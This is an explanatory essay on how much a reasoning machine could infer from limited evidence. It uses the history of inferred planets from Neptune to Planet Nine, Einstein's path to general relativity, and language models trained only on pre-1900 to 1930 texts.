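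*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* assumes for the sake of argument that three images contain enough information to discover gravity, but doubts that any machine could extract it. The paper gives the example of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. A map contains all the information needed, but checking every possible route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the age of the universe. Mathematicians have nevertheless found the shortest route through tens of thousands of cities by ruling out most of the others without checking them, so the example also shows how much computation a clever method can save. The paper's stronger argument is that a machine has to know which steps are safe to skip, and one that had seen only three frames would not know that unless its designers had built the knowledge in.

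### Whether general relativity is simpler

Since the film can't separate general relativity from Newton's law, their order on the reasoner's list depends on which one its prior favours. One physicist in the discussion of titotal's essay said that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's law, or even simpler, for a mind that knows the geometry of curved spaces as well as we know flat space. Einstein's equations fit on one line. Solving them is much harder, but the defender thought that this was a separate question from how simple they are. (Solomonoff's measure does charge for the code that solves the equations, because the program has to print the film, but it doesn't charge for the time this takes.)

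titotal answered that to simulate an apple falling in a room, a programmer would use neither theory. A constant downward acceleration gives the same film with less code. On reflection, titotal accepted that general relativity could count as the simplest explanation for someone who knew everything Einstein knew about electromagnetism and the speed of light. A reasoner with three frames wouldn't know any of that. The defender agreed that this knowledge makes general relativity much more natural, and added that the three-frame claim might well be an overstatement and was not worth defending.

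Others argued for deeper theories by asking what kind of world could contain apples. Apples need chemistry and sunlight, which Newton's laws alone don't provide. titotal replied that the animated apple needs neither. One answer was that the animation program is probably longer than the laws of physics, so a reasoner that judges theories only by length should prefer the physics. Another was that somebody must have made the picture and shown it to the machine, which is evidence about the universe. The commenter who suggested this thought a reasoner could in principle infer general relativity from an animated apple by considering which universes produce people who make such pictures, but called it unlikely.

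These arguments may well favour rich, orderly universes over a bare rule for falling apples. They give much less reason to choose general relativity in particular, because many other laws might also allow chemistry, sunlight and people with cameras.

### The claim at each strength

The weakest version of the claim is that the reasoner would include general relativity among its hypotheses. This is probably true, but the apple contributes almost nothing, since the same reasoner could list the theory after seeing three frames of a blank wall. The claim is more doubtful if the list has only five or ten entries, because the theory would then need a high rank based almost entirely on the reasoner's prior.

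Favouring a theory is a stronger requirement, and Newton's comes closer to meeting it than Einstein's. After three frames, a reasoner could reasonably give substantial probability to solid objects in three dimensions that accelerate downwards. It is less clear that it should favour a force between masses that weakens with the square of the distance. Defenders rightly say that this law is a natural candidate in three dimensions, because any influence that spreads out evenly weakens that way. titotal accepts that the law would be worth considering, but points out that three frames give no evidence that gravity varies with distance.

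Suppose it takes 20 more bits to describe a planet and its attraction than to describe a constant downward pull. The planet is then about a million times less probable at the start, and the apple's fall doesn't reduce that difference. The rest of the scene might, since a planet could also help explain the level ground and the distant light, but nobody has shown that this would save enough bits to offset the extra 20. General relativity would also need this evidence from the scene, which would hardly change its odds against Newton's law.

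Three frames are far from enough to establish either theory, but they do support some useful predictions. If the reasoner assumes constant acceleration, it can predict to within about five centimetres where the apple will be 13 frames after the start, when it has fallen 92 centimetres. The prediction would be accurate enough to catch the apple, and the same method would work equally well in a spaceship.

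## Unseen planets and stars that astronomers inferred

Astronomers have several times inferred an unseen planet or star because something visible was moving in a way they couldn't otherwise explain. They had much better data than three frames of an apple, often covering decades, and they already trusted a law of gravity. Even so, in our own solar system they were wrong far more often than right. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019) describes Neptune as the only new planet found there this way, and lists more than a dozen proposed planets that nobody has found.

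Astronomers measure distances in the solar system in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the Earth's average distance from the Sun. They measure small angles in arcseconds. There are 3,600 arcseconds in a degree, and the full Moon is about 1,800 arcseconds wide.

### Neptune

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but earlier observers had recorded it as a star, starting with John Flamsteed in 1690. By the 1840s astronomers had positions going back more than 150 years, with regular measurements for the last 60 or so. A good observatory could measure a planet's position to within a few arcseconds. The French astronomer Alexis Bouvard had calculated tables of how Uranus should move under the pull of the Sun and the known planets, but the planet was drifting from its predicted position by about 2 arcseconds a year.

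*Towards Strong AI* (2024) lists three explanations that astronomers considered. Gravity might depart from Newton's law at that distance from the Sun, the observations might be wrong, or an unseen body might be pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England independently chose the unseen body. Both assumed that Newton's law was exact and started from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the known planets' distances from the Sun that put the next planet at about 39 AU.

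The disturbance gave a good indication of the planet's direction. Uranus moves faster than anything farther out, so it eventually catches up with an outer planet and passes it. The outer planet pulls Uranus forwards before the pass and backwards afterwards. Uranus passed Neptune in about 1822, and astronomers had observations from before and after, so the date when the pull reversed showed roughly where the unseen planet had been.

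In June 1846 Le Verrier still thought his predicted position for Neptune might be wrong by 10 degrees, according to *John Couch Adams* (2020). The astronomer George Airy could see that the prediction agreed with Adams's unpublished result to within a few degrees. Le Verrier sent an improved position to the Berlin Observatory, where Johann Galle and his assistant Heinrich d'Arrest compared the sky with a new star chart. They found the planet on the night of 23 September, less than a degree from the prediction.

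The predicted orbits and masses were much less accurate, as figures from Batygin and colleagues show:

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun (AU) | 36 | 37 | 30 |
| Eccentricity of the orbit | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.008 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | 36 | 50 | 17 |

The errors in Le Verrier's orbit largely cancelled out. A planet at 36 AU takes 216 years to go round the Sun, so on a circular orbit it would have moved only 40 degrees in the 24 years after 1822, while Neptune moved 52. But Le Verrier's orbit was elongated, and his planet was near its closest point to the Sun, where planets move fastest, so it covered about 49 degrees. *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016) reports a 1946 analysis showing that this was no coincidence, because any orbit that explained Uranus's motion had to run close to Neptune's during the encounter. Fifty years later, however, Le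 Verrier's planet would have been more than 20 degrees away from Neptune.

When Neptune's true orbit became known, the American mathematician Benjamin Peirce argued that it wasn't the planet that had disturbed Uranus. He changed his mind after using the motion of Neptune's moon Triton to calculate the planet's mass. With that mass, Neptune accounted for the motion of Uranus back to Flamsteed's observation of 1690. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) recounts that Le Verrier defended himself in a similar way, saying that his method determined the planet's direction better than its distance, and that he had put the planet a little too far away but had also made it a little too big.

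Batygin and colleagues defend the predictions in the same way, saying that the predicted ratio of mass to distance squared was much closer to the truth than the predicted mass or distance alone. Their own figures only partly support this. The predicted ratio was about 1.5 times the true value for Le Verrier and 1.9 times for Adams, which is more accurate than their predicted masses but less accurate than their predicted distances.

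The two men were lucky in their timing, though, because Uranus passes Neptune only once every 171 years. If the last encounter had happened a century earlier, astronomers would have had hardly any accurate observations of it.

### The companion of Sirius

Sirius drifts across the sky by about 1.3 arcseconds a year, weaving from side to side by two or three arcseconds. If it were alone, its path would be straight. The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel found the weaving in positions that observers had measured since the 1750s, and announced it in 1844. He concluded that Sirius and an invisible companion were orbiting each other about once every half-century. He had to assume that Newton's law of gravity holds among the stars, which astronomers had begun to confirm using pairs of visible stars, and that a body as heavy as a star could be dark.

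In 1851 Christian Peters calculated an orbit of about 50 years for Sirius and the unseen companion Bessel had inferred, and the modern value is almost the same. In January 1862 the American telescope maker Alvan Graham Clark tested a new lens on Sirius and saw the companion, which is roughly 10,000 times fainter. Bessel had also inferred a companion of the star Procyon, and an observer saw that one in 1896.

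Bessel could not have learned from the wobble what the companion was, because an ordinary dim star of the same mass would have pulled on Sirius in the same way. In the twentieth century, astronomers analysed the companion's light and found that it is a white dwarf, a burnt-out star with about the mass of the Sun and the size of the Earth. Nobody in 1844 had the physics to expect such an object.

### A planet that makes another one late

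Modern astronomers can apply the same reasoning to planets around other stars. When a planet crosses in front of its star, the star dims slightly. If the planet is the only one, these transits come at regular intervals. A second planet's gravity speeds up or slows down the first, so some transits come early and others late.

In *The Detection and Characterization of a Nontransiting Planet by Transit Timing Variations* (2012), David Nesvorný and colleagues studied the star KOI-872 using less than three years of data from the Kepler space telescope. A giant planet passes in front of the star every 33.6 days on average, but these transits were early or late by much more than the timing error. The team simulated systems with a second planet and looked for orbits that would produce the same pattern of early and late transits.

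At first, two solutions fitted the data. The team tried adding a third planet, but the fits returned to the same two solutions, with the extra planet too small or too distant to matter. After further checks, they settled on a planet with 0.37 times the mass of Jupiter and a period of 57 days. The visible planet orbits the star about five times for every three orbits of the unseen planet, so the two repeatedly pass each other in nearly the same places, and the small pulls add up.

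Seen from Earth, the second planet never crosses the star, and no telescope has imaged it. The evidence for it comes from more transits of the first planet. When astronomers later fitted about four years of Kepler data, they got nearly the same mass and period as before. A wrong solution would probably have predicted times that drifted away from the new transits, so the later data tested the inference. They revealed only the planet's mass and orbit.

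### Vulcan

In 1859, Le Verrier applied his method to Mercury. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, moves forward. Le Verrier used records of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun, which went back to 1697 and gave very precise positions. After allowing for the pull of the other planets, he still couldn't explain an advance of 38 arcseconds per century (the modern value is 43).

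The unexplained advance of Mercury's perihelion was real, and Le Verrier again assumed that Newton's law was exact. He inferred that a planet or a group of smaller bodies was circling between Mercury and the Sun, and the planet became known as Vulcan. Batygin and colleagues calculate that a planet with three times the Earth's mass and an orbital period of three days would cause this advance. A lighter planet farther from the Sun could also cause it.

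Soon after Le Verrier published his result, a French country doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and Le Verrier calculated an orbit for it. Several other people reported sightings over the next twenty years. But observers who looked for Vulcan at the predicted times, or near the Sun during eclipses, could not confirm any of these sightings. Vulcan did not exist, and in 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity predicts the extra 43 arcseconds without it.

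Astronomers had considered that Newton's law of gravity might be wrong. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury's predicted motion would match observations if gravity weakened with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. But this change would also turn the Moon's orbit by about an extra 140 arcseconds per century, which calculations of the Moon's motion ruled out within a decade. That was a good reason to reject Hall's law, but it didn't show that Newton's was right.

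Changing the law of gravity was the right way to explain Mercury's orbit but would have been a mistake with Uranus. Mercury is about fifty times closer to the Sun than Uranus is, and Newton's law and general relativity differ much more there. The successful prediction of Neptune had made Newton's law more credible where gravity is weak, but it didn't guarantee that the law was accurate close to the Sun.

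### Planet X

Neptune's gravity did not quite account for the discrepancies in the motion of Uranus. The American astronomer Percival Lowell believed that another planet caused the remaining discrepancies, which were a few arcseconds at most. He called it Planet X and estimated its mass at about seven times Earth's. The observatory he founded searched for it, but Lowell died in 1916 without finding it.

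In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto at Lowell's observatory by comparing photographs of the same part of the sky. It was about 6 degrees from one of Lowell's predicted positions. Pluto seemed to be another planet found by prediction, as Neptune had been, but it was about six times fainter than expected and appeared as a point, whereas a planet of the predicted mass should have shown a visible disc. In 1931 astronomers put its mass at about that of the Earth, and later estimates kept falling. After the discovery of its moon Charon in 1978, astronomers could measure Pluto's mass accurately for the first time. According to Batygin and colleagues, it is about 0.002 times the Earth's mass, 3,200 times less than the mass predicted for Planet X.

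The planet Lowell was looking for was not needed to explain the supposed discrepancies. Voyager 2 measured Neptune's mass more accurately when it flew past in 1989. In 1993 the astronomer Myles Standish showed that reducing the value used for Neptune's mass by half a per cent removed the discrepancies.

Pluto's closeness to Lowell's predicted position was a coincidence, and not a very unlikely one. Lowell's calculations allowed two positions on opposite sides of the sky, and an object placed at random along the band where the planets move would be within 6 degrees of one of them about one time in 15. Other astronomers were also making predictions, so it was fairly likely that at least one would be close to a real object. William Pickering, for example, proposed seven planets between 1909 and 1932, with masses from 0.045 to 20,000 times the Earth's.

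### Barnard's star and Nemesis

Barnard's star is a faint red star only six light-years away. Peter van de Kamp, an astronomer at Swarthmore College, spent decades looking for a wobble in its path like the one Bessel had found in Sirius. In 1963 he announced a planet somewhat heavier than Jupiter, with a period of 24 years, based on more than 2,400 photographic plates taken since 1916. The wobble was only about 0.025 arcseconds, or just over a thousandth of a millimetre on the plates. Van de Kamp later proposed two planets instead of one.

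But many of the plates shared the same errors, which averaging could not remove. In 1973 George Gatewood and Heinrich Eichhorn examined plates from other observatories and found no such wobble. The same year, van de Kamp's colleague John Hershey showed that another star on the Swarthmore plates had jumped at the same times as Barnard's star. The jumps matched dates when technicians had worked on the telescope's lens. In 2024 and 2025 astronomers used a different method to find four planets around Barnard's star, but these are unrelated to the wobble on the plates. All four are lighter than the Earth and orbit the star in less than a week.

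In the 1980s astronomers inferred an unseen star from fossils. Some palaeontologists had argued that mass extinctions happen about every 26 million years, based on 12 extinctions over 250 million years. The astronomers suggested that the Sun had a dim companion, Nemesis, which disturbed distant comets once per orbit and sent some towards the Earth. A 26-million-year orbit would put Nemesis about 88,000 AU away on average. Infrared surveys have since found no such star, and one excluded anything as heavy as Jupiter out to 82,000 AU. Batygin and colleagues call the evidence for regular extinctions tenuous, so there may have been no pattern to explain.

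### Planet Nine

Astronomers have not yet settled whether Planet Nine, the best-known unseen planet today, exists. Batygin and Brown (2016), in *Evidence for a Distant Giant Planet in the Solar System*, studied icy bodies whose very elongated orbits take them far beyond Neptune. *Observational constraints on the orbit and location of Planet Nine* (2016) notes that all the well-determined orbits with an average distance of more than 227 AU had their perihelia within 94 degrees of each other. The argument for the planet began with six such bodies, and six random directions would fall within an arc that narrow about 0.7 per cent of the time. The orbits were also tilted in similar ways, and Batygin and Brown put the probability that both patterns arose by chance at 0.007 per cent.

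The planets would gradually turn these orbits at different rates, so an accidental alignment should have disappeared long ago. Batygin and Brown's simulations showed that a planet with about ten times the Earth's mass could maintain the alignment if its elongated orbit pointed the opposite way. It would also explain why some distant bodies never come near Neptune and why others have orbits almost perpendicular to those of the planets. In 2016 they estimated the planet's average distance from the Sun at 700 AU. By 2021 they had revised the distance to about 380 AU and the mass to about 6.2 Earth masses.

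The main objection is that the clustering may reflect where astronomers have looked. These bodies shine by reflected sunlight, so they become 16 times fainter when their distance doubles, and telescopes usually find them only near perihelion. Surveys that cover just part of the sky will therefore mostly find bodies whose perihelia are in that part. In 2021 Kevin Napier and colleagues analysed 14 bodies from surveys whose coverage they could model, and found no evidence of clustering. But *A Far-Infrared Search for Planet Nine Using AKARI All-Sky Survey* (2025) says that a 2021 study that found no clustering could not rule out the planet because of its limited area.

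Brown and Batygin (2019), in *Orbital clustering in the distant solar system*, had already calculated the biases for the bodies known at the time. They found that an even distribution of orbits would produce clustering this strong only once in 500 times. This is a serious reply, but it also means that the original figure of 1 in 14,000 overstated the case by a factor of nearly 30. They still considered a planet the most viable explanation in *The orbit of Planet Nine* (2021).

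Siraj, Chyba and Tremaine (2026), in *Measuring Apsidal Clustering*, found a way to cancel out most of the bias. If a survey finds a body and astronomers know the size and shape of its orbit, the body must be either approaching its perihelion or moving away from it. These two possibilities put the perihelion on opposite sides of the place where the survey found the body, and uneven coverage of the sky doesn't favour one over the other. Siraj and colleagues therefore use only one bit of data from each body, which is whether it is approaching or moving away, and check whether the answers point towards a common direction.

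This method gave a result of 2.7 standard deviations with 21 bodies but 1.9 with 25, mainly because two newly found bodies don't fit the pattern. The direction of any clustering was also very uncertain and could lie anywhere in about half of the sky, so Siraj and colleagues think earlier searches concentrated on too small an area.

Even 1.9 standard deviations may overstate the evidence. Siraj and colleagues seem to calculate this figure as if their fit had only one adjustable number, but it has three, one for the strength of the clustering and two for its direction. With all three taken into account, randomly oriented orbits would look at least this clustered about 30 per cent of the time. They also used only bodies beyond 160 AU because that limit gave the strongest result. The clustering is now only weak evidence for a planet, though none of this rules one out.

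In November 2026 a team led by Patryk Sofia Lykawka proposed a rival planet, "Planet X2", with only 1.5 to 2 times the mass of the Earth, that would come within about 200 AU of the Sun, according to *Astronomers uncover new evidence in the hunt for a missing planet*. *Scientists Find Evidence of Earth-Like Planet Hiding Beyond Neptune* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Jonti Horner, a member of the team, said that either planet, both or neither might exist. Quite different planets can apparently explain the same odd orbits, and the differences go beyond the usual trade-off between a planet's mass and its distance.

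### The search in late 2026

No one has confirmed a sighting of Planet Nine. Astronomers have looked for it in several surveys of visible light and in infrared data, where a cold planet would glow faintly. In *Constraints on Planet Nine's Orbit and Sky Position* (2016), Matthew Holman and Matthew Payne instead used several decades of positions of Pluto and other distant bodies. Planet Nine's pull should have shifted those positions slightly. For many possible orbits, including the calculated shifts made the fit to the observed positions worse, so Holman and Payne could rule out large areas of the sky.

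The best hope is now the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which scans the southern sky every few nights. It started its main ten-year survey at the end of June 2026, as the Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026) announced. La Opinión's *Por qué los científicos creen que están cerca de resolver el misterio* (2026) reports that astronomers expect it to find more than 40,000 new bodies beyond Neptune. If the clustering is real, a larger sample should make it much clearer, and Rubin might also photograph the planet.

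Holman, Jurić and colleagues (2026), in *2026 ED138*, report that a search of Rubin's early images found 2,440 previously unknown bodies beyond Neptune. The one that appears to be the largest, 2026 ED138, is between 612 and 1,530 kilometres across, depending on how much light its surface reflects. The search software linked ten points of light, seen on eight nights over 35 days, into one moving object. In Vanguardia's *Un nuevo planeta enano es detectado más allá de Plutón. Posiblemente*, Holman says that the discovery is not direct evidence for or against Planet Nine, but that a body the size of Mars or larger could easily still be out there.

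Telescopes had photographed 2026 ED138 many times before anyone noticed it. Holman and colleagues found it in images from 2016 to 2023, and *OGLE Pre-discovery Observations of the Dwarf Planet Candidate 2026 ED138* (2026) reports that another team identified it on 13 photographic plates from 1937 to 2000. It is bright enough for skilled amateurs to see, but people had missed it because it lies far to the south and close to the crowded star fields of the Milky Way, where another point of light is easy to overlook.

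### What greater intelligence could add

In the successful inferences, the law of gravity was reliable where astronomers applied it, the disturbance was well above the measurement error, and there were few plausible causes. Astronomers could then check the result with a new observation. They inferred Vulcan from a strong signal, but the law of gravity they used was unreliable in that case. The supposed disturbances behind Lowell's Planet X and van de Kamp's planets were not well above the measurement error. Nobody yet knows whether there is a signal of Planet Nine.

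A superintelligence could probably have avoided some of these mistakes with the data available at the time. Plates at van de Kamp's own observatory showed other stars jumping along with Barnard's star, and he could have checked them ten years before Hershey did. Lowell did not have Voyager's measurement of Neptune's mass, but a more careful analysis could have shown how sensitive his result was to a small error in that mass, which would have given him good reason to doubt Planet X.

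Greater intelligence would also help a reasoner list possible causes. A reasoner that considered many laws of gravity as seriously as unseen planets might have been less confident in Vulcan. It could have reasoned that a planet heavy enough to disturb Mercury should be visible during an eclipse, and tested Hall's law against the Moon's motion as soon as it thought of the law. It is harder to say whether it would have arrived at general relativity.

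Sometimes the observation needed to find an object already exists in old records. The French astronomer Jérôme Lalande's observatory recorded Neptune as a star on two nights in May 1795. The two positions differed slightly, and the observers assumed the first was a mistake. A reasoner with access to those records might have suspected a planet half a century before Galle observed it, without using data on Uranus. Similarly, 2026 ED138 had been on photographic plates since 1937. A superintelligence with the world's astronomical archives might find many such objects quickly, because it could check its guesses against an enormous number of past observations.

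Calculating Neptune's position was in one sense a modest inference, because narrowing the direction from the full 360 degrees to within one degree either way takes about 7.5 bits of evidence. But that evidence was specific to Neptune and came from decades of measurements of Uranus, which Neptune was pulling on. The film of the apple contains practically none of it. For Planet Nine, the 25 distant bodies that Siraj and colleagues used supply 25 yes-or-no answers, and a superintelligence that analysed them in the same way would get no more. To settle whether Planet Nine exists, it would have to find the planet in an old image or wait for Rubin to take new ones.

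## General relativity as a test: Einstein's evidence and AI trained on old texts

The astronomers who inferred unseen planets already had a law of gravity, but Einstein had to find a new one to explain Mercury's orbit. Because he had so little evidence about gravity, people with opposite views of machine intelligence cite him as an example. Yudkowsky thinks his success shows that a good reasoner needs far less data than scientists usually demand. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it shows that learning from data is not enough to find such a theory. Several groups have begun training AI only on old texts, partly to find out whether a machine could repeat discoveries like Einstein's.

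### What Einstein had to work with

Einstein's oldest clue was that all bodies fall equally fast. According to Zahavy's *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Newton confirmed this with pendulums to about one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later confirmed it to one part in a billion.

Newton's theory doesn't explain why all bodies fall at the same rate. The pull on a body depends on its gravitational mass and its resistance to acceleration depends on its inertial mass, but the theory doesn't require the two to be equal. If every difference up to one part in a thousand had been equally likely, the chance of the two masses agreeing to one part in a billion would have been one in a million, so Eötvös's result gave about 20 bits of evidence that they are exactly equal.

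Einstein also had his 1905 theory of special relativity, which holds that the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, and that they all measure the same speed of light. The theory conflicts with Newton's law of gravity, under which gravity acts instantly at any distance. Einstein could therefore tell that Newton's law needed replacing, although it agreed with almost every observation.

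In 1907, while writing a review of special relativity, Einstein realized that a person falling off a roof would feel no gravity. Similarly, someone in a closed box can't tell whether the box is standing on a planet or accelerating through empty space. He called this the happiest thought of his life, and physicists now call it the equivalence principle. By 1912 he had used it to work out that gravity bends light and slows clocks.

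The one known failure of Newton's law was Mercury's unexplained advance of 43 arcseconds per century.

Einstein still lacked the mathematics. In 1912 he turned to a friend in Zurich, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, who showed him Riemann's geometry of curved spaces. Grossmann found the right measure of curvature and derived from it a quantity nearly identical to the one in the final theory. But they rejected it because they believed it didn't reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak. According to Zahavy, the geometry was fine, but what they had assumed about weak, unchanging gravity was wrong. In 1913 they published a different theory, known as the *Entwurf* (German for "sketch"), with ten complicated equations that had no clear geometric meaning.

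Einstein spent two years trying to justify the *Entwurf* theory. It predicted an extra turn in Mercury's orbit of only 18 arcseconds per century, and it couldn't account for rotation. In November 1915, knowing that the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem, he returned to his earlier approach and submitted four papers in four weeks. The third, on 18 November, gave the correct figure for Mercury, and the fourth, a week later, contained the final equations.

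### How far the evidence had narrowed the choice

Yudkowsky argues in *Einstein's Arrogance* that picking one theory out of so many already takes most of the evidence needed to be sure of it. In a later essay, *Einstein's Speed* (2008), he says he thinks Einstein got that evidence mainly from the other laws of physics and made little use of measurements of gravity. Einstein worked out what those laws had in common and asked what a law of gravity of the same kind would look like. Yudkowsky considers this ordinary induction at a higher level, in which the known laws are the data and the next law is the prediction.

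A 1971 theorem by the mathematician David Lovelock supports this view. If gravity is the curvature of a four-dimensional spacetime, and its equations involve no more than second derivatives (rates of change of rates of change) and guarantee the local conservation of energy and momentum, then Einstein's equations are the only ones possible, apart from the values of two constants. Someone who had settled on these requirements would need little more data.

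Physicists have also inferred unobserved particles by requiring a theory to make sense. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a paper about automated discovery, gives the Higgs particle as an example. Without the Higgs or something similar, the theory of the time predicted probabilities above 100 per cent for certain high-energy collisions. Experimenters therefore knew roughly where to look, and they found the particle in 2012. But the theory itself already rested on a huge number of measurements.

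The clues Einstein had before November 1915 did not lead everyone to the same theory. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that was consistent with special relativity and in which all bodies fall equally fast. It was also simpler than Einstein's, because it described gravity with one number at each point instead of ten. According to Nordström's theory, gravity doesn't bend light, and Mercury's orbit should turn about 7 arcseconds per century in the wrong direction.

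Mercury was therefore more useful for choosing between new theories than for showing that a new theory was needed. In 1915 Einstein cited an astronomical estimate of 45 arcseconds, give or take 5. If the errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 5, this estimate was about two million times as probable under general relativity as under the *Entwurf* theory, which is 21 bits of evidence for general relativity. Newton's law with unseen matter was much harder to rule out. If that matter could have produced any value from 0 to 100 arcseconds with equal probability, the estimate favoured general relativity by only about three bits.

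Einstein's confidence is also a less reliable sign of good evidence than Yudkowsky suggests. In March 1914 Einstein wrote to his friend Michele Besso that he no longer doubted his *Entwurf* theory, whether or not the coming eclipse expedition succeeded, but he abandoned the theory the following year. He also spent much of his last three decades searching for a theory that would unify gravity and electromagnetism, relying heavily on mathematical simplicity, and never found one.

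Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the *Entwurf* theory was close, since it already treated gravity as a property of curved spacetime. By 1913, Einstein's evidence had apparently led him to the right family of theories, though not yet to the correct one. To find that one, he needed to correct a mathematical mistake, which a superintelligence might have done in an afternoon.

### Whether Einstein learned the theory from data

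Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning, using terms from the philosopher Charles Peirce. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising fact. Zahavy thinks language models are already good at induction and quickly getting better at deduction, but can't make the abductive "jump" to new basic assumptions.

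Zahavy argues that induction couldn't have produced general relativity, because a machine-learning program improves by reducing its prediction errors and Newton's law made hardly any. To explain Mercury's orbit, such a program would probably have added a planet rather than given up flat space. Zahavy argues that Einstein instead drew on his bodily experience of gravity when he imagined a falling observer. Zahavy thinks AI will need something similar and suggests "world models", simulated environments in which an AI can act and see what happens.

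Zahavy and Yudkowsky agree that Einstein didn't get his theory by fitting equations to measurements of gravity. They disagree about what else counts as data. If special relativity and the laws of electromagnetism count, Einstein had a serious error to correct, because Newton's instantaneous gravity contradicted them. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find such contradictions in the scientific literature. He also thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* notes his further concession that language models can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis.

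The remaining dispute is whether a machine could come up with the assumptions. Zahavy makes a good case that a program improving Newton's theory in small steps would have got stuck, because replacing flat space makes a theory more complicated before it makes it simpler. This is less of a problem for Yudkowsky's superintelligence, which would compare complete theories and wouldn't need every step to be an improvement. But Yudkowsky doesn't explain how a real machine would search through so many theories.

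Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, doubt that bodily experience is necessary. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in fixed amounts, each equal to a constant times the light's frequency. He reached this idea mathematically, without imagining how anything felt. They also mention two replies to Zahavy by other writers. One is that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations from special relativity and quantum theory, by working out how a particle that carries gravity must behave. The other is that a diagram may be enough to show that two separately known things are the same. These examples make it hard to believe that a machine needs a body to find general relativity, although Feynman's derivation depends on physics that nobody had in 1915.

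Balani and Panda offer a different explanation for why language models can't jump to new theories. They say that Planck gave up classical physics because it predicted that a hot object would radiate infinite energy, an error too serious to accept. A language model whose internal settings no longer change faces no such consequence for its errors, so nothing forces it to abandon a bad rule. They cite results in which accuracy fell from 100 to 17 per cent as causal problems got harder, while the models' outputs showed almost no increase in uncertainty.

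Balani and Panda's history is doubtful. Planck was responding mainly to new measurements of heat radiation made in Berlin, which disagreed with the accepted formula. In October 1900 he found a formula that fitted them, and over the next two months he worked out a theory for it. Physicists made the infinite energy central to the story only later. It's also unclear what the cost of error is supposed to predict, since they use it to explain both why Planck gave up a theory and why Ludwig Boltzmann kept defending his belief in atoms. A superintelligence could also keep learning from its mistakes, so an argument about models with fixed settings doesn't apply to it.

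### The Einstein test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity. He thinks this would be a good test of general intelligence in a machine, according to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report based on an article in *Nature*.

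The most detailed version of the Einstein test can be applied to any major discovery. A committee of experts chooses a discovery without telling the AI's developers and collects what people knew before it. The AI may learn only from this collection. The testers then explain which problems puzzled scientists at the time, without emphasizing the clues that turned out to matter.

The AI can also ask for experiments. The testers provide any result that was available at the time or that scientists could have obtained then. If the experiment wasn't feasible with the equipment of the period, the AI can design another approach, which the testers must have carried out. The AI passes if it produces a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. The proposal doesn't specify how much time and computing power the AI gets, or how many discoveries it has to repeat.

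Hassabis's choice of 1911 as the cutoff makes the test much easier than a 1904 cutoff would. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity, the equivalence principle and a first calculation of how much the Sun bends starlight. The model's training text would therefore already contain the idea that Zahavy considers the crucial jump. The model would still have to find the right geometry and the final equations, which took Einstein another four years, but this is much closer to the deductive work that Zahavy expects machines to manage.

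### Three models trained on old texts

The independent researcher Michael Hla used an even earlier cutoff. He trained his language model, Machina Mirabilis, on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from books and newspapers written before 1900. He filtered out references to Einstein, quantum mechanics and other later physics. He then trained the model further on about 2,600 physics texts by writers such as Newton, Faraday and Maxwell, and on about 53,000 questions and answers that taught it to respond to requests.

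Hla gave the model descriptions of observations that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. For general relativity, he described Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. According to 张, the model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the modern idea of light quanta. But most of its attempts failed, and Hla concluded that even the near misses were plausible-sounding imitation rather than physical understanding.

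The answer about pulses may also be less original than it looks, because the model was trained on Newton's writing, and Newton thought that light consisted of particles. On general relativity, the model failed even though Hla's prompt included the elevator thought experiment, which is a strong hint towards the equivalence principle.

A larger model, talkie, has a training cutoff at the end of 1930. Nick Levine and his colleagues built it partly to see whether it could anticipate later scientific results. It can't be used to test whether a machine would discover relativity, because the theory was already famous by then.

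*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a third model, TypewriterLM, trained on English texts from 1700 to 1913. The researchers say that models without later knowledge are crucial for the Einstein test, but they tested theirs on school science, everyday reasoning and history. It would be badly prepared for relativity anyway, because nearly 98 per cent of its training text comes from one collection of library books and only 0.13 per cent from the Royal Society's scientific papers. The training texts are also in English, while Einstein published in German.

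Luo and colleagues gave all three models the same tests. They call Hla's model GPT-1900, after its code repository. The school science questions are multiple choice, and guessing would get about 25 per cent right.

| | Machina Mirabilis | TypewriterLM | talkie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (parameters) | 3.3 billion | 7.2 billion | 13 billion |
| Training text (tokens) | 22 billion | 54 billion | 260 billion |
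| Last year of text | 1899 | 1913 | 1930 |
| Easier school science questions | 36.7% | 43.3% | 55.8% |
| Harder school science questions | 23.9% | 27.9% | 35.6% |
| Earlier events described and dated correctly | 5.6% | 6.2% | 34.5% |
| Later events described correctly | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

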